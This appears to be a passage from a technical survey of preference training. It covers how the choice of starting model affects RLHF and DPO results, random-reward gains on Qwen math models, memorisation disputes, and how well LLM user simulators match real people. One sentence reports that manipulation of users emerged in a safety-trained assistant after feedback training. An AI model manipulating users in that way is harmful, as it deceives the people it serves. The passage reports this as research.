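Starting from a downloaded model also makes results easier to compare. If two groups use the same one, the starting model can't explain differences between their results. Papers on new methods often report two settings, as *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) does. Its "Instruct" setting uses the released assistants from the Llama and Mistral families. Its "Base" setting first fine-tunes the corresponding base models on demonstrations, so preference training doesn't start from a base model in either setting.

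### What the objective does with a rare behaviour

The formula for the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective has a short proof. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side only moves the reward inside the logarithm. The terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1, so call their sum $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$. The objective then becomes

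$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big]$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

Now suppose that some answers ask the user a clarifying question, that these answers earn 1 unit more reward than the rest, and that nothing else affects the reward. If the reference policy asks such a question with probability $p_0$, the ideal policy asks one with probability $p$, where

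$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\, e^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.2$, a reward advantage of 1 unit multiplies the odds of asking a clarifying question by $e^5 \approx 148$. A model that asked 0.1% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 999 and ends at 148 to 999, so it asks about 13% of the time. A model that asked 20% of the time starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 148 to 4, or about 97%. A researcher who tested only the first model would conclude that preference training mostly fails to teach clarifying questions, while one who tested only the second would conclude that it teaches them almost perfectly. For the first model to reach 97% as well, asking would have to earn 2.1 units more reward than not asking, instead of 1.

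The size of the effect depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Share before training | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 28% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The starting model hardly matters to the ideal policy when the penalty is weak enough. AlpacaFarm's best setting with human labels was $\beta = 0.02$, where one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. But training stops long before reaching the ideal policy. The best PPO model in AlpacaFarm's simulation came from step 40.

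Until then, what the policy can learn depends on what it happens to write. If it asks a clarifying question 0.1% of the time and writes 64 answers to a prompt, the chance that even one of them asks is

$$1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 6\%$$

At a rate of 20%, at least one such question is practically certain. The rare behaviour will still appear in a large dataset, since even at a rate of 0.1%, 64 answers to each of 10,000 prompts would include about 640 examples.

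Most preference datasets have far fewer answers per prompt. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of answers, exactly one answer would show it in about 20 of AlpacaFarm's 10,000 pairs, compared with 3,200 pairs for a behaviour that appears in 20% of answers. AlpacaFarm's label noise would also reverse the label on about five of those 20 pairs.

Researchers can add answers from other models to give annotators more to choose between, but the reference policy still constrains the trained model's behaviour. *Pre-DPO* (2025) instead changes the reference policy to a model that has already been through preference training. SimPO, one of the methods tested in that paper, has no reference model, so the starting model affects its results only through the parameters and answers that training begins with.

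### AlpacaFarm's gains before any preferences

In AlpacaFarm's human evaluations, supervised fine-tuning (training on demonstrations) raised LLaMA 7B's win rate from 7% to 44%, and PPO then raised it to 55%, so fine-tuning supplied 78% of the total gain. Its share is larger on the Bradley–Terry scale, where fine-tuning added about 2.4 units of reward and PPO added about 0.4. Simulated judges produced similar win rates of 11%, 37% and 47% at the same three stages.

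Preferences can still matter to anyone who already has an assistant. Much of the early gain probably came from teaching the model to answer the question at all, and more demonstrations can't repeat that gain. Every preference method in the study started from the fine-tuned model, so it is unknown what PPO would have done for the raw LLaMA.

How much a model gains from preference training depends on what the demonstrations did not teach it. AlpacaFarm's starting policy gave answers averaging 278 characters. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, it listed them without explanation. Picking the best of 16 answers with a reward model raised the average to 570 characters, and PPO turned the list into five numbered explanations. The annotators favoured longer answers, so a released assistant that already explains itself fully would have less to gain from added length. AlpacaFarm's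 11-point gain may therefore overstate how much the same labels would improve such an assistant.

### Random rewards that improved some models

The clearest evidence that a starting model can produce a result by itself comes from mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers usually train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

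In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models using several rewards that carried progressively less information. Their main starting model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Before this training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Rule for giving a reward | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | +29.1 points |
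| The answer matches the starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| The answer matches a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| The answer is inside a box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

The coin toss is the strangest result. If rewards are unrelated to the answers, every answer has the same expected reward, so the ideal policy under this objective is the reference policy, and training should change nothing. The 21 points must have come from how the algorithm updates the policy, how the test measures it, or both.

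Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models, bringing the total to ten. Qwen models often improved with poor rewards, whereas Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly showed little change or got worse. Models from the same family tended to behave alike. OLMo2-7B and a version of it fine-tuned on demonstrations both needed correct rewards to improve much.

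A habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before training explains part of the difference. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions and made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of the solutions with code right, compared with 28% of those without. Training raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%, even when the rewards were random.

The researchers got much of the gain without training. When they forced every solution to begin "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell by 21.6 points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

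Fine-tuning can also create such a habit. The OLMo2 base model never wrote code for these problems, while the fine-tuned version wrote it 98% of the time and was right less often with code than without it. Rewarding boxed answers or wrong answers made the fine-tuned version worse. When Shao and colleagues also withheld the reward from any solution that contained Python, the same two rules improved its accuracy by 8.9 and 5.5 points. An almost uninformative reward could therefore help or harm the model, depending on which habits it strengthened.

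### The dispute over memorised answers

Other researchers suspect that Qwen had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Neither model completed any problems from LiveMathBench, a newer set.

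They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. This is good evidence against the idea that any mathematically strong model benefits from random rewards. It doesn't quite isolate memorisation as the cause, because long sums are a different task from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

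Wu and colleagues also found that wrapping a question in Qwen's official chat format badly hurts the base model's performance, so its measured starting accuracy is too low. Much of the gain from training came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that training should at least improve on the results of a better prompt.

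Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the network. They copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain carried over. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20 as where the model retrieves stored answers. They could raise or lower the model's accuracy on problems it had probably memorised by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. They found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.

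Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues also saw a small gain on LiveMathBench, and it came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They think the model may have learned to lay out its solutions better.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the gains from random rewards are not limited to Qwen models or explained by contamination alone. In one run with random rewards, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150. A more stable version of the training also produced gains, while a small Qwen2.5-Math model did not improve in the same way. They conclude that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already correct, so random rewards do less damage. But they also report that the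 Llama model's base and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this model is a poor choice for ruling contamination out.

Researchers also disagree about the algorithm's role. GRPO clips its updates, usually so that a single update can't raise a token's probability by more than about a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.5 has to stop at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 never reaches its limit, which would be 1.02. Shao and colleagues think this favours whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, performance in their runs rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues found that clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs, and that switching it off often improved the results. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help.

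*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the role of the starting model easier to see by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers, so that differences in what the models write don't affect the training. Both checkpoints also received the same random rewards, but their results still differed. The number of correct answers that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference, since it was the same for both.

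Memorisation and formatting probably account for much of Qwen's jump on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Whatever the causes, a researcher who tested only Qwen could have credited a useless reward with a large improvement.

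### What carries over to preferences

All of these experiments reward answers that a program can check, so they don't measure how people's or models' preferences change a policy. Unlike a request for advice, which has many good answers, a maths problem has one answer that a model can memorise. We therefore can't use the 21 points from random rewards to estimate what random preference labels would do. DPO also lacks the clipping that GRPO and PPO use.

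An improvement after training doesn't prove that the labels caused it. Researchers can test this by training another copy of the starting model on the same pairs, with labels chosen by coin toss. In theory, DPO should then leave the policy unchanged, because each answer in a pair is equally likely to be labeled the winner. If the win rate rises anyway, some of the gain with real labels probably doesn't come from preferences either. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 recommends such controls for reinforcement learning, along with tests on several model families.

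A released model may already be contaminated for preference research, since its developer may have trained it on the same public preference data that a researcher is about to use, or on text by the model that will later judge it. Researchers can detect memorised maths questions by giving a model the start of a problem and checking whether it can complete the rest, but it is harder to show that a model has already learned an annotator's preferences.

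### The undisclosed history of released models

Outsiders often don't know how a company trained the assistant they are using. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues complained that companies published too little about their methods. Researchers had been using OpenAI's instruct models for some time, but had only recently learned that Davinci003 was the one model in the series trained with PPO.

If the hidden training included preferences, they don't disappear when new training starts. Suppose the developer trained a base model $\pi_b$ with a reward $r_1$ and a penalty $\beta_1$, and a researcher uses the result as the reference policy for a reward $r_2$ and a penalty $\beta_2$. Applying the formula for the ideal policy twice gives

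$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_b(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

The finished model reflects both the developer's reward and the researcher's, and the researcher knows only the second. Suppose the developer's annotators marked clarifying questions down by 1 unit, the researcher's annotators mark them up by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.2 both times. The two rewards cancel, so the finished model asks clarifying questions as often as the base model did. The researcher would see a large rise but could not tell that it only reversed the earlier training.

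Safety training before release also makes harmful answers rare, so an experiment on whether new feedback can teach harmful behaviour is less likely to produce it. If the behaviour doesn't appear, that is weak evidence that the feedback is harmless, since a model without safety training might have learned it. A positive result is stronger evidence that feedback can teach harm, as when Williams and colleagues saw manipulation emerge in an assistant that had been through safety training.

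Training on text written by other models is a further complication. The Llama model that Chen and colleagues used had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it was no longer a typical Llama. In a milder case, AlpacaFarm took its demonstrations from the Alpaca dataset, which Stanford researchers had generated with Davinci003, the model used as the opponent in every comparison. Fine-tuning therefore taught LLaMA to imitate its opponent, which may help explain why its win rate stopped near 44% before PPO.

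Public training data removes some of the guesswork about where a model's habits come from. Shao and colleagues included OLMo2 partly because others can search its data for the origin of its habits. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* uses two starting models, a Llama base model fine-tuned on the public Tülu 3 collection of demonstrations and Meta's own assistant. The fine-tuning data is public for the first, but the data used to train its base model is private.

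### One method, several starting models

Training on preference data may not remove the differences between base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and control. Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, meaning warmth and connection to others. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models with identical data and settings.

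This study comes closest to the question here because it uses preference data, though it tests reward models and not finished assistants. It matters for methods like PPO because the starting policy can also be the basis of the reward model, as the fine-tuned LLaMA was in AlpacaFarm. Starting from a different model there would have changed the scores as well as the answers, even with the same human labels.

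Papers that run a preference method from both "Base" and "Instruct" starts are mostly designed to show that it beats its rivals in each setting, and are less suited to measuring what the start contributes. *Pre-DPO* uses a public preference dataset for its base versions of Llama and Qwen but builds new datasets from the instruction-tuned models' own answers, so if a method gains more in one setting, either the start or the data could be responsible. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* uses one dataset throughout, which makes its comparison cleaner, and reports gains for its method across the settings. The two starts still differ in the amount and kind of earlier training, and in any preferences the developer had already taught the model.

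In mathematics, Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its instruction-tuned version the same training with random rewards, and the base model improved much more. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had already been through reinforcement learning, and almost none of the rewards improved them much. Researchers can therefore underrate a good method if they test it on an assistant with little room to improve, or overrate a poor one if they start from a base model with a skill it isn't yet using.

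In further tests, two published methods that need few or no correct answers worked on Qwen models but often failed to improve the others. A result can therefore hold for a whole family of models and still fail outside it, and the same may be true of rankings of preference methods.

### A shared standard or several starts?

A shared starting model lets laboratories compare methods. If one group trains Llama with DPO and another trains Qwen with PPO, the difference in their scores is weak evidence about which method is better. AlpacaFarm's ranking is meaningful because every preference method started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA. Researchers can also learn a standard model's quirks over time, such as its usual answer length or its tendency to favor a certain format, and allow for them.

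Qwen2.5-Math had become the usual choice for open research on reinforcement learning in mathematics, and Shao and colleagues list many papers whose conclusions rest mainly or entirely on Qwen. Repeating those experiments on Qwen would have confirmed the results without revealing that they depended on the model. The same could happen in preference research if everyone used one version of Llama.

A shared starting model is still useful for direct comparisons, preferably one with public training data and no earlier preference training. A claim that one method is generally better should also hold for a model from another family, and training with random preference labels should produce no gain from either starting model. Most methods train in under two hours on models of AlpacaFarm's size, so cost is a weak reason to omit these runs at that scale.

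## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Preference research on conversations needs someone to write the user's messages as well as label the answers, and researchers usually give the writing to a prompted assistant. There is good reason to doubt that assistants imitate users well, because developers train them to write complete, orderly and agreeable answers. Real users leave things out because typing is a chore, phrase their requests badly and stop without saying goodbye. Comparisons with real people mostly support this doubt, but their results differ on which simulators behave most like real users.

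*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prompting a model to play a user can override its training as an assistant. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o then wrote the user's next message. In 61% of cases, the message offered an answer to the user's own question. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation where the real user had ended it. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on both tests, so the problem doesn't seem to be a lack of ability. The paper gives no figure for real users on the question test, and some people would surely have guessed too.

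### People and simulators on the same tasks

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The tasks come from τ-bench, a test for *agents*, which are assistants that can also look up and change records. A customer receives a brief, such as returning an air purifier, and chats with the agent of an online shop or an airline. A program then checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. A language model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues also recruited Americans online to play the part, with three different people on each task. They used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

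Their *User-Sim Index* is the average of six scores, each out of 100:

- *Communication style* covers features such as message length, politeness and the share of messages with three words or fewer.
- *Information pattern* is about how early and how densely the user gives details such as order numbers.
- *Clarification* includes expressions of doubt and certainty, questions, and pushback like "you already asked".
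- *Error reaction* counts signs of frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- *Outcome calibration* compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people.
- *Evaluation* compares the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent with people's answers.

The four scores for behaviour all use the same formula. If a feature has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, the simulator's score for that feature is

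$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o scores $200 \times 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) \approx 48$ for politeness. The communication style score is the average over all the features in that group.

For outcome calibration, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks $n_b$ at each level:

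$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

The calibration score is $100 \times (1 - \mathrm{ECE})$. The evaluation score uses the same formula but replaces ECE with the average difference between the simulator's ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

People scored 92.7 on the index when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index tended to rise with general ability only among the GPT models.

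The widest gap was in communication style, where people scored 87.4 and no simulator scored above 60.8. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". With the same brief, GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant just repeated "Wrong reservation", while the simulated customer apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a different trip. Zhou and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such behaviour is.

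Simulated customers are generally easier to serve than real ones. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Success here means passing τ-bench's database check, which is a poor guide to whether customers think the conversation succeeded. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and judged a third of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful.

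A simulator can also have a realistic success rate without behaving realistically. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between two groups of people, but it scored only 60.3 on the full index.

For preference research, how simulated users rate an agent may matter more than how they behave in conversation, because the ratings can become the training signal. Zhou and colleagues closely compared GPT-5.1's ratings with the participants' ratings of the same conversations. When asked whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1 answered an average of 1.11 steps higher than people did. Its overall scores for the agent were also higher than people's, by 18% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

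Better instructions may not be enough to make simulators realistic. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Polite messages dropped from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on these tasks. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, when the human rate was 1.3%.

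Most of the fall in the index came from the error-reaction score, and the formula exaggerates small changes in rare behaviour. A drop in emotional messages from 1.3% to 0.7% lowers the score for that feature by 30 points. But the calibration error also rose, from 0.18 to 0.29, so the new prompt made the simulator worse at predicting the agent's success. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a small first attempt and don't claim that prompting can't work.

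### Which people does a simulator resemble?

The participants in that study all lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. The Americans described themselves either as White speakers of Standard American English or as Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). GPT-4o was the agent for every participant and also played the simulated customer. The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries, with calibration error in percentage points.

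| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

Success rates did not differ significantly (in the statistical sense) between countries, but they did between the two American groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4% of the AAVE speakers'. With simulated customers, it succeeded on 50.0% of the same tasks, which was almost exactly right for the Standard American English speakers but nearly 11 points too high for the AAVE speakers. The gap between the two groups was largest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Because race and dialect were correlated in the sample, the study can't separate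 their effects.

Measures of style would not have revealed this difference. Both American groups wrote about 12.5 words per message and were polite in a little under 20% of messages, compared with 39.2% for the simulated customers. But the agent more often took a correct action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, when it served AAVE speakers (39.0% of tasks) than when it served Standard American English speakers (25.2%).

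Changing the simulator's prompt improved its fit for some groups and worsened it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use politeness sparingly, its fit improved for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but got worse for Standard American English speakers and, slightly, for Nigerians. When they gave the simulated customer a typical name and a home city, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

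The choice of model for the simulated user also affects results. In a separate test on all 115 shopping tasks, a GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may have seen the public tasks during training, and Seshadri and colleagues couldn't tell whether that or greater ability explained the higher success rate. A nine-point difference could reverse a comparison between two agents tested with different simulators.

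#### Errors in both directions

Simulated customers made the agent look better on some tasks and worse on others. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the agent's success rate across five simulated runs. On tasks where the agent failed every simulated run, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, its success rate with people was only 39.0%.

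Part of this pattern is probably an artefact of the sorting. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the "hardest" tasks may have been unlucky and would have looked easier in another five runs with the same simulator. A simulated success rate of zero also can't be too high, only too low. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by judging a task's difficulty from the agent's average success across all their simulators.

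The results with people are an imperfect guide to real users too, because the participants were also playing a part. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of the failures with the simulator. They see this as the ambiguity and misunderstanding that real users naturally bring. Some of it may come from paid participants misreading a brief, a mistake someone returning their own air purifier wouldn't make. If so, the agents would do better with real customers than either study suggests, and the success rates with simulators are less inflated than they look.

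### Training a model to write the user's messages

Naous and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator, UserLM, instead of looking for a better prompt. They used WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and trained the model to predict what the user typed rather than the replies, which an assistant would be trained to predict.

GPT-4o first read each conversation and wrote a short statement of the user's goal, such as getting recommendations for places to see in Algeria. Take a conversation with the goal $g$, user messages $u_1, \dots, u_K$ and assistant replies $a_1, \dots, a_K$. For each message $u_k$, the training minimises

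$$-\log p_\theta(u_k \mid g, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1})$$

A final example trains the model to produce an end-of-conversation marker after the last reply, so $K$ messages yield $K + 1$ examples. About 344,000 conversations gave a little over a million examples. The goals deliberately leave out details, because a simulator given every detail simply repeats them. The simulator still needs a goal so that researchers can steer it towards the task they want to study.

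To see how well the model had learned, they measured its *perplexity* on real users' messages:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tokens of the messages. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers measured perplexity on the PRISM conversations, which were not in UserLM's training data. The 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted to act as the user, had 36.3.

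#### Why a base model was the better start

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM once from a Llama base model and once from the assistant that Meta had made from it. They compared the two 8-billion-parameter versions on several tests:

| Test (scores out of 100) | Started from the assistant | Started from the base model | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
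| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 8.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 57.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Probability of human authorship, from an AI-text detector | 56.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Keeping to the role of user | 95.5 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests something else | 97.8 | 94.7 | – |

The version that began as a base model wrote much more like real users. Naous and colleagues suspect this is because people wrote most of the text a base model learns from, while assistants learn largely from synthetic text, which is far from how users write. The larger of the two assistants they tried was also the worse starting point, giving UserLM a perplexity of 27.3 with the 8-billion-parameter assistant and 18.5 with the 1-billion-parameter one. As with starting policies, a million new examples didn't erase the effects of earlier training. But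 starting from the assistant made UserLM slightly better at keeping to its role and goal, which could matter when a simulator has complicated instructions.

#### The fall from 74.6% to 57.4%

Naous and colleagues then had simulators play users who want help with a maths word problem or a short Python program. They ran ten conversations for each of 65 tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant solved 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They consider the lower figure more realistic.

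The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because no real users attempted these tasks. Most of the fall came from the maths problems, where the assistant's success dropped from 85% to 46%. UserLM revealed only 76.5% of the information in those problems, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o. The assistant needed all of it, so many of the failures may have come from missing information rather than from difficulty with human ways of writing. In programming, where the two simulators revealed similar amounts, success fell from 70% to 63%. Some of that fall may have occurred because UserLM tends to add its own requirements, such as a name for the function.

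The experimenters also shaped UserLM's behaviour. They discarded any message longer than 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once. Real users with a maths problem may well paste in all of it, so UserLM's habit of revealing the problem gradually was partly the experimenters' choice. They also stopped it from ending conversations and from opening a message with "I", "You" or "Here", which it had been doing too often.

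Researchers have since tried reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a judge model wrote a criticism of each attempt by the simulator. The simulator tried again with the criticism in its prompt, and GRPO then trained it on both attempts. On a benchmark based on UserLM, the resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.575. Ordinary GRPO without the written criticism had already reached 0.863, so most of the gain came from training on the task rather than from the criticism. A high score on such a benchmark also doesn't mean that the model would behave like Zhou and colleagues' customers.

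### The range of behaviour

The style scores in the User-Sim Index compare averages, so a simulator could do well even if all its customers were much alike. Mehri, Laban and colleagues tested whether simulators reproduce the whole mix of real users' behaviour (*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, 2026).

Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each user's goal to 24 simulators. A language model then described the user's behaviour in each real and simulated conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers converted these descriptions into numerical vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. The distribution $P$ is the share of real users in each cluster, and $Q$ is the share of simulated ones.

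The KL divergence can compare the two in either direction. $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is large when the simulator misses things that real users often do, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is large when it does things that they rarely do. Suppose there were only two clusters, and that 30% of real users but only 1% of simulated ones were in the terse cluster. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \approx 0.78$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \approx 0.31$, and the larger figure reflects the missing terse users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence combines both kinds of error by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$:

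$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Mehri and colleagues found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing between real users with similar goals. The simulators closest to real users were Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding, at 0.246, and UserLM for writing, at 0.411, though UserLM's training data overlaps with the test conversations. In a preliminary test on writing, a Qwen base model came closer to real users than its instruction-tuned version did, which supports what Naous and colleagues found about starting points.

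Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at asking for alternatives and rejecting proposed solutions when it played a user who wanted code. But it rarely reproduced terse, businesslike or commanding users, and it added thanks, greetings and farewells that real users seldom use. Zhou and colleagues found much the same faults in customer service.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to a Qwen model from 2026. Some of the difference in behaviour may come from the difference in assistants, and the comparison between real users doesn't control for that.

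Many of the simulators were more like one another than like people. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much lower than between any simulator and real users. Agreement among several simulators is therefore weak evidence that people would give the same result. Mixing simulators helped slightly, as choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation lowered the divergence from real users to 0.226.

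### Simulators with a user profile

The most favourable evidence comes from simulators that have information about particular users. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and an assistant on maths tutoring or document writing. The researchers tested how closely several kinds of simulator matched people's messages and their ratings of assistants. The best simulators had profiles that described traits such as a user's background and writing style. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements on both tasks, and the researchers then used them to compare 18 assistants.

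A high rank correlation with people is compatible with the generous ratings that Zhou and colleagues found. Rank correlation depends only on order, so a simulator that rated everything one point too high would still correlate perfectly with people. Inflation that is the same for every assistant doesn't change which one rates best, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know whether users would be satisfied.

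It may also explain why profiles helped here when Zhou and colleagues' prompt didn't. They told every simulated customer to be hesitant, gradual and easily annoyed, but people differ in these respects. The names and cities that Seshadri and colleagues supplied varied but gave almost no information about how a particular person writes. Even with detailed profiles, GPT-4o was poor at guessing individual favourites in *PRISM-X*.

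### Why UserLM looks human on some tests and not on others

UserLM has the lowest perplexity on real users' messages in Naous and colleagues' tests and the closest match to real behaviour in writing conversations. On the User-Sim Index it scores only 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. HumanLM-opinion, another fine-tuned simulator, has an even stranger record. It nearly ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the closest match to real users in coding, but comes last of 31 on the index, with 46.9. The measures capture different things:

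| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts what real users typed next | Whether its own messages stay on task over a whole conversation |
| User-Sim Index | Average behaviour, outcomes and ratings on tasks with a fixed brief | Variety among users |
| Divergence between clusters | How common each kind of behaviour is | Whether the user states the facts of the task correctly |
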